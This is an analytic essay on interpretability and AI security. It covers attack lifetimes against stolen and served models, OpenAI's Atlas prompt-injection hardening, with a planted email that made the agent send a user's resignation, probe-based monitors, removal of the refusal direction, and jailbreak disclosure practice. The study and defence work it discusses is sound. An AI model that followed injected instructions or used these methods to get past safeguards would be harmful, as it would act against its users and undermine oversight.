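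None of this hinders someone who just wants to run the copy. For attacks on the service, the developer's advantage depends on how long attacks take to build, how soon the developer changes the model, and how many attacks keep working afterward.

### How long an attack stays usable

Suppose a thief steals a version on the day of its release and the developer replaces it after 60 days. An attack that takes 30 days to build is usable for 30 days. If interpretability cuts the building time to 10 days, the attack is usable for 50. If the developer also works faster and replaces each version after 20 days, the faster attack is usable for only 10 days, and the slower one isn't ready before its target is replaced.

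These figures assume that no attack works on the next version. Suppose instead that half of the attacks survive each replacement. The faster attack still has 10 days against the first version. It then has a 1/2 chance of working throughout the next 20-day version, a 1/4 chance of working throughout the one after that, and so on. Its expected usable time is

10 + 20 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 10 + 20 = 30 days.

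If each version lasts T days, an attack takes b days to build (with b less than T), and a share s of attacks survives each replacement, an attack is usable for an expected (T − b) + T × s / (1 − s) days. The table adds a case with a higher survival rate. In the rows with 20-day versions, the attack that takes 30 days to build is ready halfway through the second version, so it works only if it survives the first replacement.

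| Each version lasts | Attacks that survive each replacement | Expected use of a 30-day attack | Expected use of a 10-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | none | 30 days | 50 days |
| 20 days | none | 0 days | 10 days |
| 20 days | 50% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 20 days | 90% | 171 days | 190 days |

When 90% of attacks survive, building an attack three times as fast adds 19 days of use. Lowering the survival rate to 50% cuts the faster attack's use by 160 days, so the survival rate can matter more than the attacker's speed.

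The calculation leaves out detection. If the developer notices an attack after four days of use and needs three more to block it, the attack lasts a week, even if the model version would have stayed in service longer.

### How long attacks and repairs take

Paid testing of Anthropic's safeguards gives some idea of how long attacks take to develop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes testers who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found four methods that got past an older set of filters on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Against the newest set, they found one method that worked on more than five of the questions, after 30 hours.

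Thirty hours is about four working days, so the attack would be usable for about 56 days of a version's 60-day deployment. If knowledge of the model's internals saved as much time here as it did in Collu and colleagues' automated searches, the attack would be usable for about 59 days, only 5% longer.

But the 30 hours cover only the work behind the one success. The testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, or 217 eight-hour days. A small team might finish that much work before the next version only with a faster method. Interpretability could therefore matter more against a well-defended service than against a weak one, if it speeds up this kind of work as much as it speeds up an automated search.

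There is less evidence about repair times. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US military from about 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND estimated that developing a patch for an AI system would take days to weeks and installing it would take hours. They called the time needed to notice an attack highly variable and partly a matter of luck, but did not measure any of these times.

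OpenAI has described one commercial repair in detail. Its Atlas browser includes an AI agent that reads web pages and email and acts for the user. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, which is known as prompt injection. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that social media users were already sharing successful attacks of this kind on Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, explains how the company looks for such attacks itself:

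1. An AI model trained as an attacker proposes a hidden instruction.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the instruction, and repeats the cycle several times.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that succeeded.

In one test, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive, although the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After finding a new class of attacks this way, OpenAI sent a retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company did not report how long this took. The two months between the first public attacks and the update don't measure it, because the update responded to attacks OpenAI had discovered internally.

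OpenAI attributes its lead over outside attackers partly to its white-box access and to seeing the agent's reasoning, which it does not show to customers. Someone who stole the model could run it and read its reasoning, which would reduce that lead. Retraining would restore some of it, because the thief couldn't see the new version's reasoning. OpenAI still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It doesn't mention using interpretability to find or repair these weaknesses, so the case only shows the value of being able to retrain.

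### Whether attacks survive an update

No public study seems to have measured how many attacks carry over between successive versions of a commercial model. The RAND study offers a distant comparison, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that labeled 73% of its test images correctly, then altered the images to fool it. When the attacker had an exact copy of the classifier, accuracy fell to 8%. When the attacker had to build a substitute with different data and a different design, accuracy fell to 18%. The attacker without a copy therefore lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points, about 85% of the 65-point drop achieved with a copy.

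Zhang and colleagues also considered a defense against theft in which the owner trains several models in advance and switches to another if someone steals the one in use. The attacker can then use the stolen copy only as a substitute for the new model. But the owner has to divide the training data among the models, which makes each one weaker. With three models, accuracy under attack was only 10% to 12%, hardly better than the 8% when the attacker had an exact copy. The researchers conclude that the defense usually does more harm than good unless theft is very likely.

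A language model developer can retrain its existing model without dividing its data. However, the new version will resemble the old one more than a separately trained model would, which may help attacks on the old version work on the new one. Two versions of the same model might share more weaknesses than the small and large Qwen models that Collu and colleagues compared, but nobody has shown how many they share.

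An update aimed at a known attack works much better. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block six kinds of jailbreak after seeing one successful example of each. They had a language model write up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks of each kind, then trained a filter on these and on harmless requests. New jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions 93.6% less often. Much of this reduction came from the generated examples. Jailbreaks of both sorts succeeded on average 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with them. The filter was separate from the chat model, so a developer could update it without waiting for the model's next version.

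The RAND study found a similar result for radar. Simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detection model's score from 57 to 32, and retraining on images with reflectors raised it to 56. In both studies, the developer knew what it was defending against, which suggests that an attack's survival depends largely on whether the developer has seen it. If the survival rate in the illustration were 6.4%, the share of success left to altered jailbreaks, the 10-day attack would be usable for about 11 days instead of 30.

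Real attackers would probably succeed more often than the altered jailbreaks that Peng and colleagues chose in advance, because an attacker could keep adjusting a jailbreak until it got past the updated filter. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward from the model's answer. Someone with a very effective attack may use it rarely, to avoid giving the developer an example.

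### Monitors outside the stolen file

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published accounts of probes built for commercial services.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared these with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job:

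| Type of error | Simple averaging probe | Best-tested new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests within very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
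| Attack requests using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests disguised by an AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe scores each word or fragment and takes the mean, so a long harmless text can hide a short harmful request. Suppose the request's 10 fragments each score 5, the other 990 each score −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The average is −0.94, so the request gets through. The new probe takes weighted averages over groups of 10 neighboring fragments and uses the highest. Here the highest is 5, so it flags the request.

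Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. Combining the two gave the lowest error rate, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

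Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Both were separate from the chat model, so the company could update them for new threats. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three successors, the last of which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | Share of ordinary traffic refused | High-risk weaknesses found |
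|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last two rows show interpretability's contribution most clearly. In the system without a probe, the small classifier read all traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute reduces the total from 27.8% to 6.4% (27.8% × 0.23). The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which reduces the total further to 3.5% (6.4% × 0.55), matching the table.

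The evidence that the probe made the service harder to break is much weaker. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. Paid tests can also miss weaknesses that the most skilled attackers would find. No paid tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

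Getting past filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker, a loss that someone running a stolen copy avoids. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other.

A thief can partly reconstruct a probe that was not in the stolen file. The stolen model produces the same activations as the original, so the thief can train a similar probe and practice avoiding it. The thief would have to steal the separate classifier's weights as well. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did about which jailbreak attempts were suspicious. An input that fools a reconstructed probe may therefore still fail against the whole system. Retraining the model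 changes its activations, though the probes in Tsatsos's experiments still worked after further training.

AI companies also use activations to watch for misbehavior by their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that uses probes as its first layer. At Anthropic, Lindsey gives such monitoring as one reason the interpretability team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

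One response is to translate activations into text, which Anthropic has trained Claude to do for its own activations. Lindsey reports that the company builds production monitors on tools of this kind. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their main purpose is to catch a model's own hidden misconduct, so success at that would not show how well they detect a human attacker.

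### Where the advantage fails

A developer that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to hurry its next version. A thief who still has access to the developer's systems can also steal each new version. In the illustration with 20-day versions, that thief could build a new attack in 10 days each time and so have a working attack half of the time, even if every attack stopped working when the developer replaced the version.

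Anyone attacking a service that runs an open-weight model has this kind of access without stealing anything, because the developer publishes every new version. The company running the service can keep its filters private and update them, but attackers can study each new model as soon as it comes out and train their own probes on its activations.

Repairing a service after an attack does not undo the harm already done. Peng and colleagues consider this kind of rapid response best suited to misuse in which each failure does little damage or the attacker needs many exchanges. Blocking later requests is too late if a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

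Repairs can damage other behavior as well. In the RAND image experiments, scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but also made the classifier about 20% less accurate. Some laboratory repairs to language models made them refuse many more harmless requests. Developers have to test for such damage before releasing an update, which limits how fast they can replace a model.

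Finally, some systems rarely receive updates. If a manufacturer updates the AI in a device once a year, an attack that takes 10 days to build can work for 355 days. Military users may also fail to notice an attack. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, an enemy tries to hide a vehicle from AI that searches surveillance images, and people check only what the AI detects. They note that the military could easily train the AI against a known attack, but a successful attack produces no detection for anyone to check.

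However, an attack that works on a copy may fail in real conditions. Zhang and colleagues designed colored patches to hide a Jeep from three detection models, with complete knowledge of each model. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. They then printed the patches, attached them to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches interfered with detection at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers calculated that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, often enough to track the vehicle. The calculation assumes that failures in different frames are independent.

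In their audio tests, crude methods disrupted a speaker recognition system more than a method that required full knowledge of a model. The system identified the right person 82% of the time. Carefully calculated noise lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slight reduction in the recording's sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had designed the calculated noise to fool a speech transcription system instead.

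These results are several years old and apply only loosely to language models. Distance and camera angle made the patches fail, but a chat service receives an attacker's text exactly as written. The service differs from a stolen copy mainly in its filters and monitors and in the changes the developer later made to the model. An attacker can test an input against these only by sending it to the developer.

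## Decisions to publish or withhold interpretability findings

Most attackers learn of an interpretability finding only if someone publishes it, so researchers affect the offense-defense balance when they decide what to release. The best-documented such decision concerns the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues released their code with the paper on it and defended the decision in a short ethics statement.

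### The reasons for publishing the refusal direction

In the statement, Arditi and colleagues argue mainly that attackers could already remove the refusals of open-weight models by fine-tuning, so a simpler method would not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They add that the language models of 2024 may have posed a relatively low risk of misuse, though they thought the risk could soon become significant. They also wanted to build scientific agreement on how fragile current safeguards are, so that policymakers could take it into account.

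The argument about fine-tuning concerns what an attacker can do, and the experiments support it, but it is less useful for predicting how many people will remove a model's refusals. Suppose 100 people would spend a week doing so, and 1,000, including those 100, would spend an afternoon. A method that shortens the work to an afternoon gives the first 100 no new ability, but it multiplies the number of people who do it by ten. Something similar happened after another developer turned the method into an automated tool, and the monthly number of new models with safeguards removed nearly quadrupled. But more producers do not necessarily cause more harm, because one shared copy serves everyone who wants it, and people had been sharing such copies since 2023.

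Arditi and colleagues could also have argued that others would soon have found the same thing. Two of them had posted early experiments online in 2023, and other researchers had bypassed refusals by adding directions to a model's activations or by switching off selected neurons. This argument doesn't count under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, which is to make the decision one would want the whole field to make. If every group had kept quiet, people without research training would probably have relied on fine-tuning for longer to remove refusals. But developers would have lacked the finding too, and Yu and colleagues used it the year it was published to build a repair that needed little extra computation. Whether publication was the better policy therefore depends partly on whether companies that release weights use such repairs, and there is little public evidence that they do.

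The argument that models were too weak to be dangerous becomes less convincing with time, because researchers cannot withdraw a method after others have copied it, and people can later apply it to stronger models. But the weakness of the 2024 models is also a reason to publish early, since it gave developers time to respond before a model without refusals could do much damage.

### Positions on openness

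In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues favor open research because outside scrutiny and replication reveal failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They argue that dual use calls for care in deploying and evaluating interpretability methods rather than restrictions on the research. They released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior, and to withhold an analysis when the harm warrants it. For example, a detailed account of how a model refuses dangerous questions could help users word such questions to avoid refusal. Researchers can still publish general methods while withholding the details of particular safeguards. However, Barez and colleagues do not want developers to depend on secrecy, and suggest testing a system against adversaries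 who fully know its safeguards.

Another concern is that sufficiently capable models might learn from published methods how to encode information in ways that resist analysis. Developers could partly address this by leaving such papers out of the training data, and other researchers could still read them.

An earlier debate, in 2023, was about a different harm. Some AI safety researchers feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful models sooner, before anyone knew how to make them safe.

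Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no general rule for publishing interpretability findings would work. They wanted researchers to judge each finding by how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities, to publish widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and to show riskier work at first only to a few trusted people and organizations. They knew of very few capability gains that had come from interpreting particular networks, but thought this might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful. They also expected a small number of decisions to account for most of the impact. A researcher who has published several minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

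In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the most capable AI. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and acknowledged that secrecy slows research and would hinder the field's growth. But Soares expected that if the field became successful enough to matter for safety, it would come across serious capability improvements first, and would have to become private before then. Soares proposed a network across organizations whose members would share findings freely with one another and commit to not using them to build more powerful AI. Soares considered it much more important to stop publishing research that aims directly at greater capabilities.

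Others thought the drawbacks of secrecy would be too great. Neel Nanda argued that the choice of research projects matters more than publication rules, since most work that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. A reader of Soares's essay objected that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use and modify them. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily inspect their own models.

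### From faster progress to attacks

Some of these arguments also apply to attacks. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few decisions to matter most, which fits the record so far, since a single finding led people to upload thousands of models with refusals removed. Software for removing refusals also improves as people use it, as defenders' tools do.

Soares's view that the field could stay open for some time is less reassuring when the concern is attacks. Researchers found the refusal direction by doing little more than averaging activations, at a time when they could not read most of what happens inside a model. A finding can evidently help attackers long before the field understands models well.

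Nanda's advice to choose other projects is also harder to follow, because a model's weakness exists whether or not anyone studies it. A developer who avoids the subject may leave the weakness for an attacker to find.

A trusted network would also need different members. Soares wanted to keep insights from people who would use them to build more powerful models, many of whom work at the leading AI companies. If the danger is an attack on a deployed model, those companies most need the finding, because only they can repair their models. A leak would also have different consequences, because few organizations have the computing power to turn an insight about capabilities into a leading model, but one person with a suitable computer can apply an insight about refusal to a downloaded model.

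### Publishing part of the work

Researchers and companies can also choose something between full publication and secrecy. The table shows the likely effects of four such choices when anyone can download the model's weights:

| Choice | Whom it slows | What outside defenders lose | Effect on capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding but not the code | People who cannot write the code | Time, and an easy way to check the result | Almost none |
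| Share the finding only with a trusted group | Most attackers, until someone leaks or rediscovers it | The finding, unless they belong to the group | Some delay, if the work is hard to repeat |
| Filter dangerous features out of a hosted tool | People who depend on that tool | Some of the features most relevant to harmful behavior | None |
| Release everything but forbid misuse | People who obey the terms | Nothing | None |

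There seems to be no well-documented case in interpretability of researchers publishing a finding useful for attack while withholding the code. Withholding the code for the refusal direction would have achieved little, because the method is simple and the paper describes it in full. It would delay attackers longer if a method took months of engineering to reproduce, but it would also burden defenders. Brugere and colleagues compared their defense with six earlier ones, and without code, a group making the same comparison would have to rebuild each from its description.

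Sharing a finding only with a trusted group slows more people, but the finding becomes harder to keep secret as the group grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member leaks it that year is 18% in a group of 10 (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% in a group of 50. A capable state could also recruit a member, break into a member's computer or repeat the research.

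How long a finding needs to stay secret depends on the model it concerns. For a deployed model, a few weeks may give the developer enough time to make a repair. For an open-weight model, the finding would have to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to misuse copies of the model.

Keeping research within a single group disadvantages researchers outside it the most. In the 2023 discussion, one supporter of this approach admitted to having no good answer for independent researchers and small organizations, who may be the most likely to test a company's claims about its own safeguards.

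Secrecy is more useful for the details of a monitor on a private model. A state cannot find the developer's probes by studying public models, and even if it stole the weights, it would have to reconstruct the probes. Auditors may need the details, but a developer can give them access without publishing.

### Goodfire's filtered steering tools

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried both filtering and restricted access. Starting in 2024, it offered public tools for steering Meta's open-weight Llama models. The tools relied on sparse autoencoders, which find units called features that each ideally represent one concept. Users could strengthen or weaken a feature, for instance to make the model talk like a pirate.

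Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) announced the first of these tools and said the company had filtered out a significant portion of the harmful features. The company also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features, and Goodfire later said it evaluates such requests carefully.

In December 2024 Goodfire extended the service to a model with 70 billion weights. It removed about 3.5% of the features for this model and about 30% for a model with 8 billion weights, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024). These figures include "dead" features, which do not respond to any text, so the share that was harmful cannot be calculated from them. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, and Goodfire attributes them to the chat records it used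 to train the autoencoders.

Goodfire also considered whether to let people download the autoencoders, and concluded that this would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological misuse or persuasion because the underlying models did not seem capable enough. This reasoning, like Arditi and colleagues' remark about the models of 2024, weakens as open-weight models improve. Goodfire said it would track the risks and develop safety tests as its work grew.

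Eighteen days later the company released autoencoders for both models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) does not mention whether the downloads left out the filtered features. Either way, people who downloaded the autoencoders could steer a Llama model on their own computers, where Goodfire's filters on requests and answers did not apply.

The filtering therefore mainly restricted people who used Goodfire's service. Anyone running a Llama model could already remove its refusals without an autoencoder. Defenders had more to lose, because a feature that responds to descriptions of crime could help detect harmful text. Steering can also help testers find weaknesses, and Goodfire worked with the testing company Haize Labs to demonstrate this. Access on request reduces the loss for researchers the company approves. But a company can stop supporting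 a hosted tool, and in February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its demo interface and API.

A company might be able to release a tool that is better for detection than for steering. Goodfire found that steering works best with smaller autoencoders near the middle of a model, and expected larger ones near the beginning or end to be better for classifying text. Publishing only the larger ones might hinder people who rely on ready-made tools for steering, but anyone with the model's weights can find steering directions in other ways, as Arditi and colleagues did.

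### Releasing interpretability tools in full

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a much larger set of tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of the open-weight Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. To produce the tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights.

Google DeepMind hopes the tools will speed up work on safeguards against problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Some of the tools are for the chat versions of Gemma, so that researchers can study how these models refuse requests. The announcement's example is a feature that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. A policy like Goodfire's might require removing such a feature, although an email service could use it to recognize fraud.

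Neither this announcement nor the team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), discusses misuse of the tools. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, lists finding new jailbreaks, along with detecting and fixing them, among the problems the tools may help with. The license lets anyone use and adapt the tools with attribution. Google may have assessed the risks internally, but the announcements do not show how it weighed them.

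Alibaba's Qwen team released similar tools for seven of its models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The team used them to detect toxic text in several languages and to create examples for safety training. It acknowledges that its safeguards against misuse are insufficient and relies on banning it. The ban may deter companies that care about their reputation or legal position, but the team cannot see what people do with the files on their own computers.

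Researchers releasing smaller tools may address misuse only in a conference checklist, in response to a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that its autoencoders and code pose no meaningful misuse risk, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a similar one-sentence answer. These judgments may well be correct. But the question does not cover whether a finding could help attackers, so researchers can answer it without considering the kind of risk that the refusal direction raised.

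Withholding large sets of autoencoders would probably hurt outside defenders more than attackers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google's earlier set, that the high cost of training autoencoders had limited research outside industry. Outside researchers who want to study many kinds of harmful behavior benefit from tools that cover a whole model. An attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing needs a single direction in the model's activations, which takes little compute to find without autoencoders. A capable state could pay to train its own autoencoders.

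Withholding a packaged tool for removing refusals would hinder unskilled attackers more than defenders. Unskilled attackers cannot write the necessary code themselves, but defenders who want to test how well a model's refusals resist removal usually can.

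## Reporting a weakness found in a particular model

Someone who finds a weakness in a particular model can usually tell its developer before telling anyone else. Security researchers have handled software flaws this way for about 30 years, and they call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, and then publishes.

### How disclosure works for software

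Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out one current version of these rules, for flaws the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic aims to publish flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Flaws reported earlier have a 90-day deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. The company generally waits 30 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

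CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University is the best-known coordinator for flaws that affect several vendors. Since 1988 it has taken reports, arranged repairs among the affected vendors and published advisories afterward (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). A separate program, CVE, assigns identifiers to publicly known flaws so that people can check whether their software is affected.

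When a software vulnerability is reported, the disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor to fix it, and the patch makes publication reasonably safe. Disclosing a model's weakness is harder, mainly because there may never be a complete patch.

### What is different about a model

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that people expect models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is therefore of little use. Someone reporting a weakness has to show a pattern, such as an easy way to get any email past the filter. The developer may reply that the behavior is within the model's normal error rate, and an outsider may be unable to check. The paper proposes that developers state in advance what each model is and isn't meant to do, and that an independent panel settle disputes.

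Repairing a weakness in a model can be very different from patching software, as a case from June 2026 shows. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By June 30 it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

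Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research organization CNAS, recommends that the government set up a permanent process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and grade them.

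Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several partners. A jailbreak for cyberattacks scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use or is easy to obtain. Graders may raise the score if nobody can repair the weakness soon. For ease of obtaining it, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public, so publishing a weakness can make it more severe.

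Models from several developers may also share a weakness. In 2023, researchers found jailbreak suffixes that worked on many requests and on several companies' models. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Advance notice let those companies block particular suffixes, but it could not give them a complete fix. Two years later, Ben-Tov and colleagues could still generate such suffixes for a small open-weight model.

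The CVE program has so far concentrated on other kinds of AI flaw. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group thinks most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that vulnerability to adversarial inputs is a property of machine learning in general. The security company Zafran says the working group would generally not give an identifier to an attack that only gets past a detector, but might if the attack exposed personal data.

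NVIDIA's argument is stronger for jailbreaks in general than for a weakness found through interpretability. If refusal in a particular model depends on a few components in one layer, the weakness is fairly discrete, and the developer may be able to reduce it by retraining. Without an identifier, a company that has built a product on that model has no standard way to learn about the problem.

### Where to send a report in 2026

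Formal channels for reporting jailbreaks are recent. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic announced an invitation-only program offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Rewards for security flaws can be much larger. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

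Many bounty programs exclude jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Ten mentioned model extraction, which can expose a company's intellectual property, and nine of those accepted reports of it. Vendors' reasons for excluding AI weaknesses included that the behavior was expected, had no clear security impact or could not be reproduced consistently. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. However, a jailbreak confined to one session can still help that user harm other people.

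Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models for jailbreaks, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report them. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's program may not disclose a weakness without the company's consent, even after it is fixed. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a nondisclosure agreement and can tell other affected companies.

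Even when a developer has a channel for reporting jailbreaks, it can be hard to find. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that its researchers tried to report to Anthropic. They wrote to the company's user-safety address in April and May 2026, received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report it. But the terms Anthropic published on May 7 for its public bounty program listed a different address for jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer now called SpaceXAI and got only an automated reply.

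Researchers also need to know that a company will not sue them. Piao and colleagues found such a promise, called a safe harbor, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. A safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. It invites jailbreak reports by email but lists adversarial testing of models among the policy's exclusions, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who reports a jailbreak. New laws may not help much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten US state bills included a safe harbor for a related group, security researchers who use AI in their work.

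### Whether one developer will tell another

A researcher cannot assume that a report to one company will reach the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected company.

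Some sharing may happen out of public view. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the subjects covered. But the group's director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that it has only six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not include Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which publish widely used open-weight models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement more and to reveal how much they use it.

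Longpre and colleagues built a shared reporting form to reduce the work of contacting everyone. It has six required fields and can send one report to all the developers, coordinators and databases the researcher selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a coordination center whose subscribers choose which subjects they hear about. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. If companies that run an open-weight model also subscribed, a researcher could reach them without knowing who they were.

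### A weakness shared by three models

Suppose a university researcher studies an open-weight model and finds that its refusals depend heavily on a few components in one layer. Inputs that interfere with those components also work on two closed services, A and B. Such transfers do occur. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading commercial systems.

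The researcher should tell A and B first, on the same day, because both can protect their users by repairing their models. Soon afterward, the researcher should tell the open-weight model's developer and ask it not to release a repaired version until A and B have repaired theirs. Otherwise, anyone could compare the old and new weights and learn where the weakness was while the two services were still exposed. The researcher should also warn companies that run the open-weight model for customers, since they can add filters. If the weakness could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the researcher should also inform a government body that tests models.

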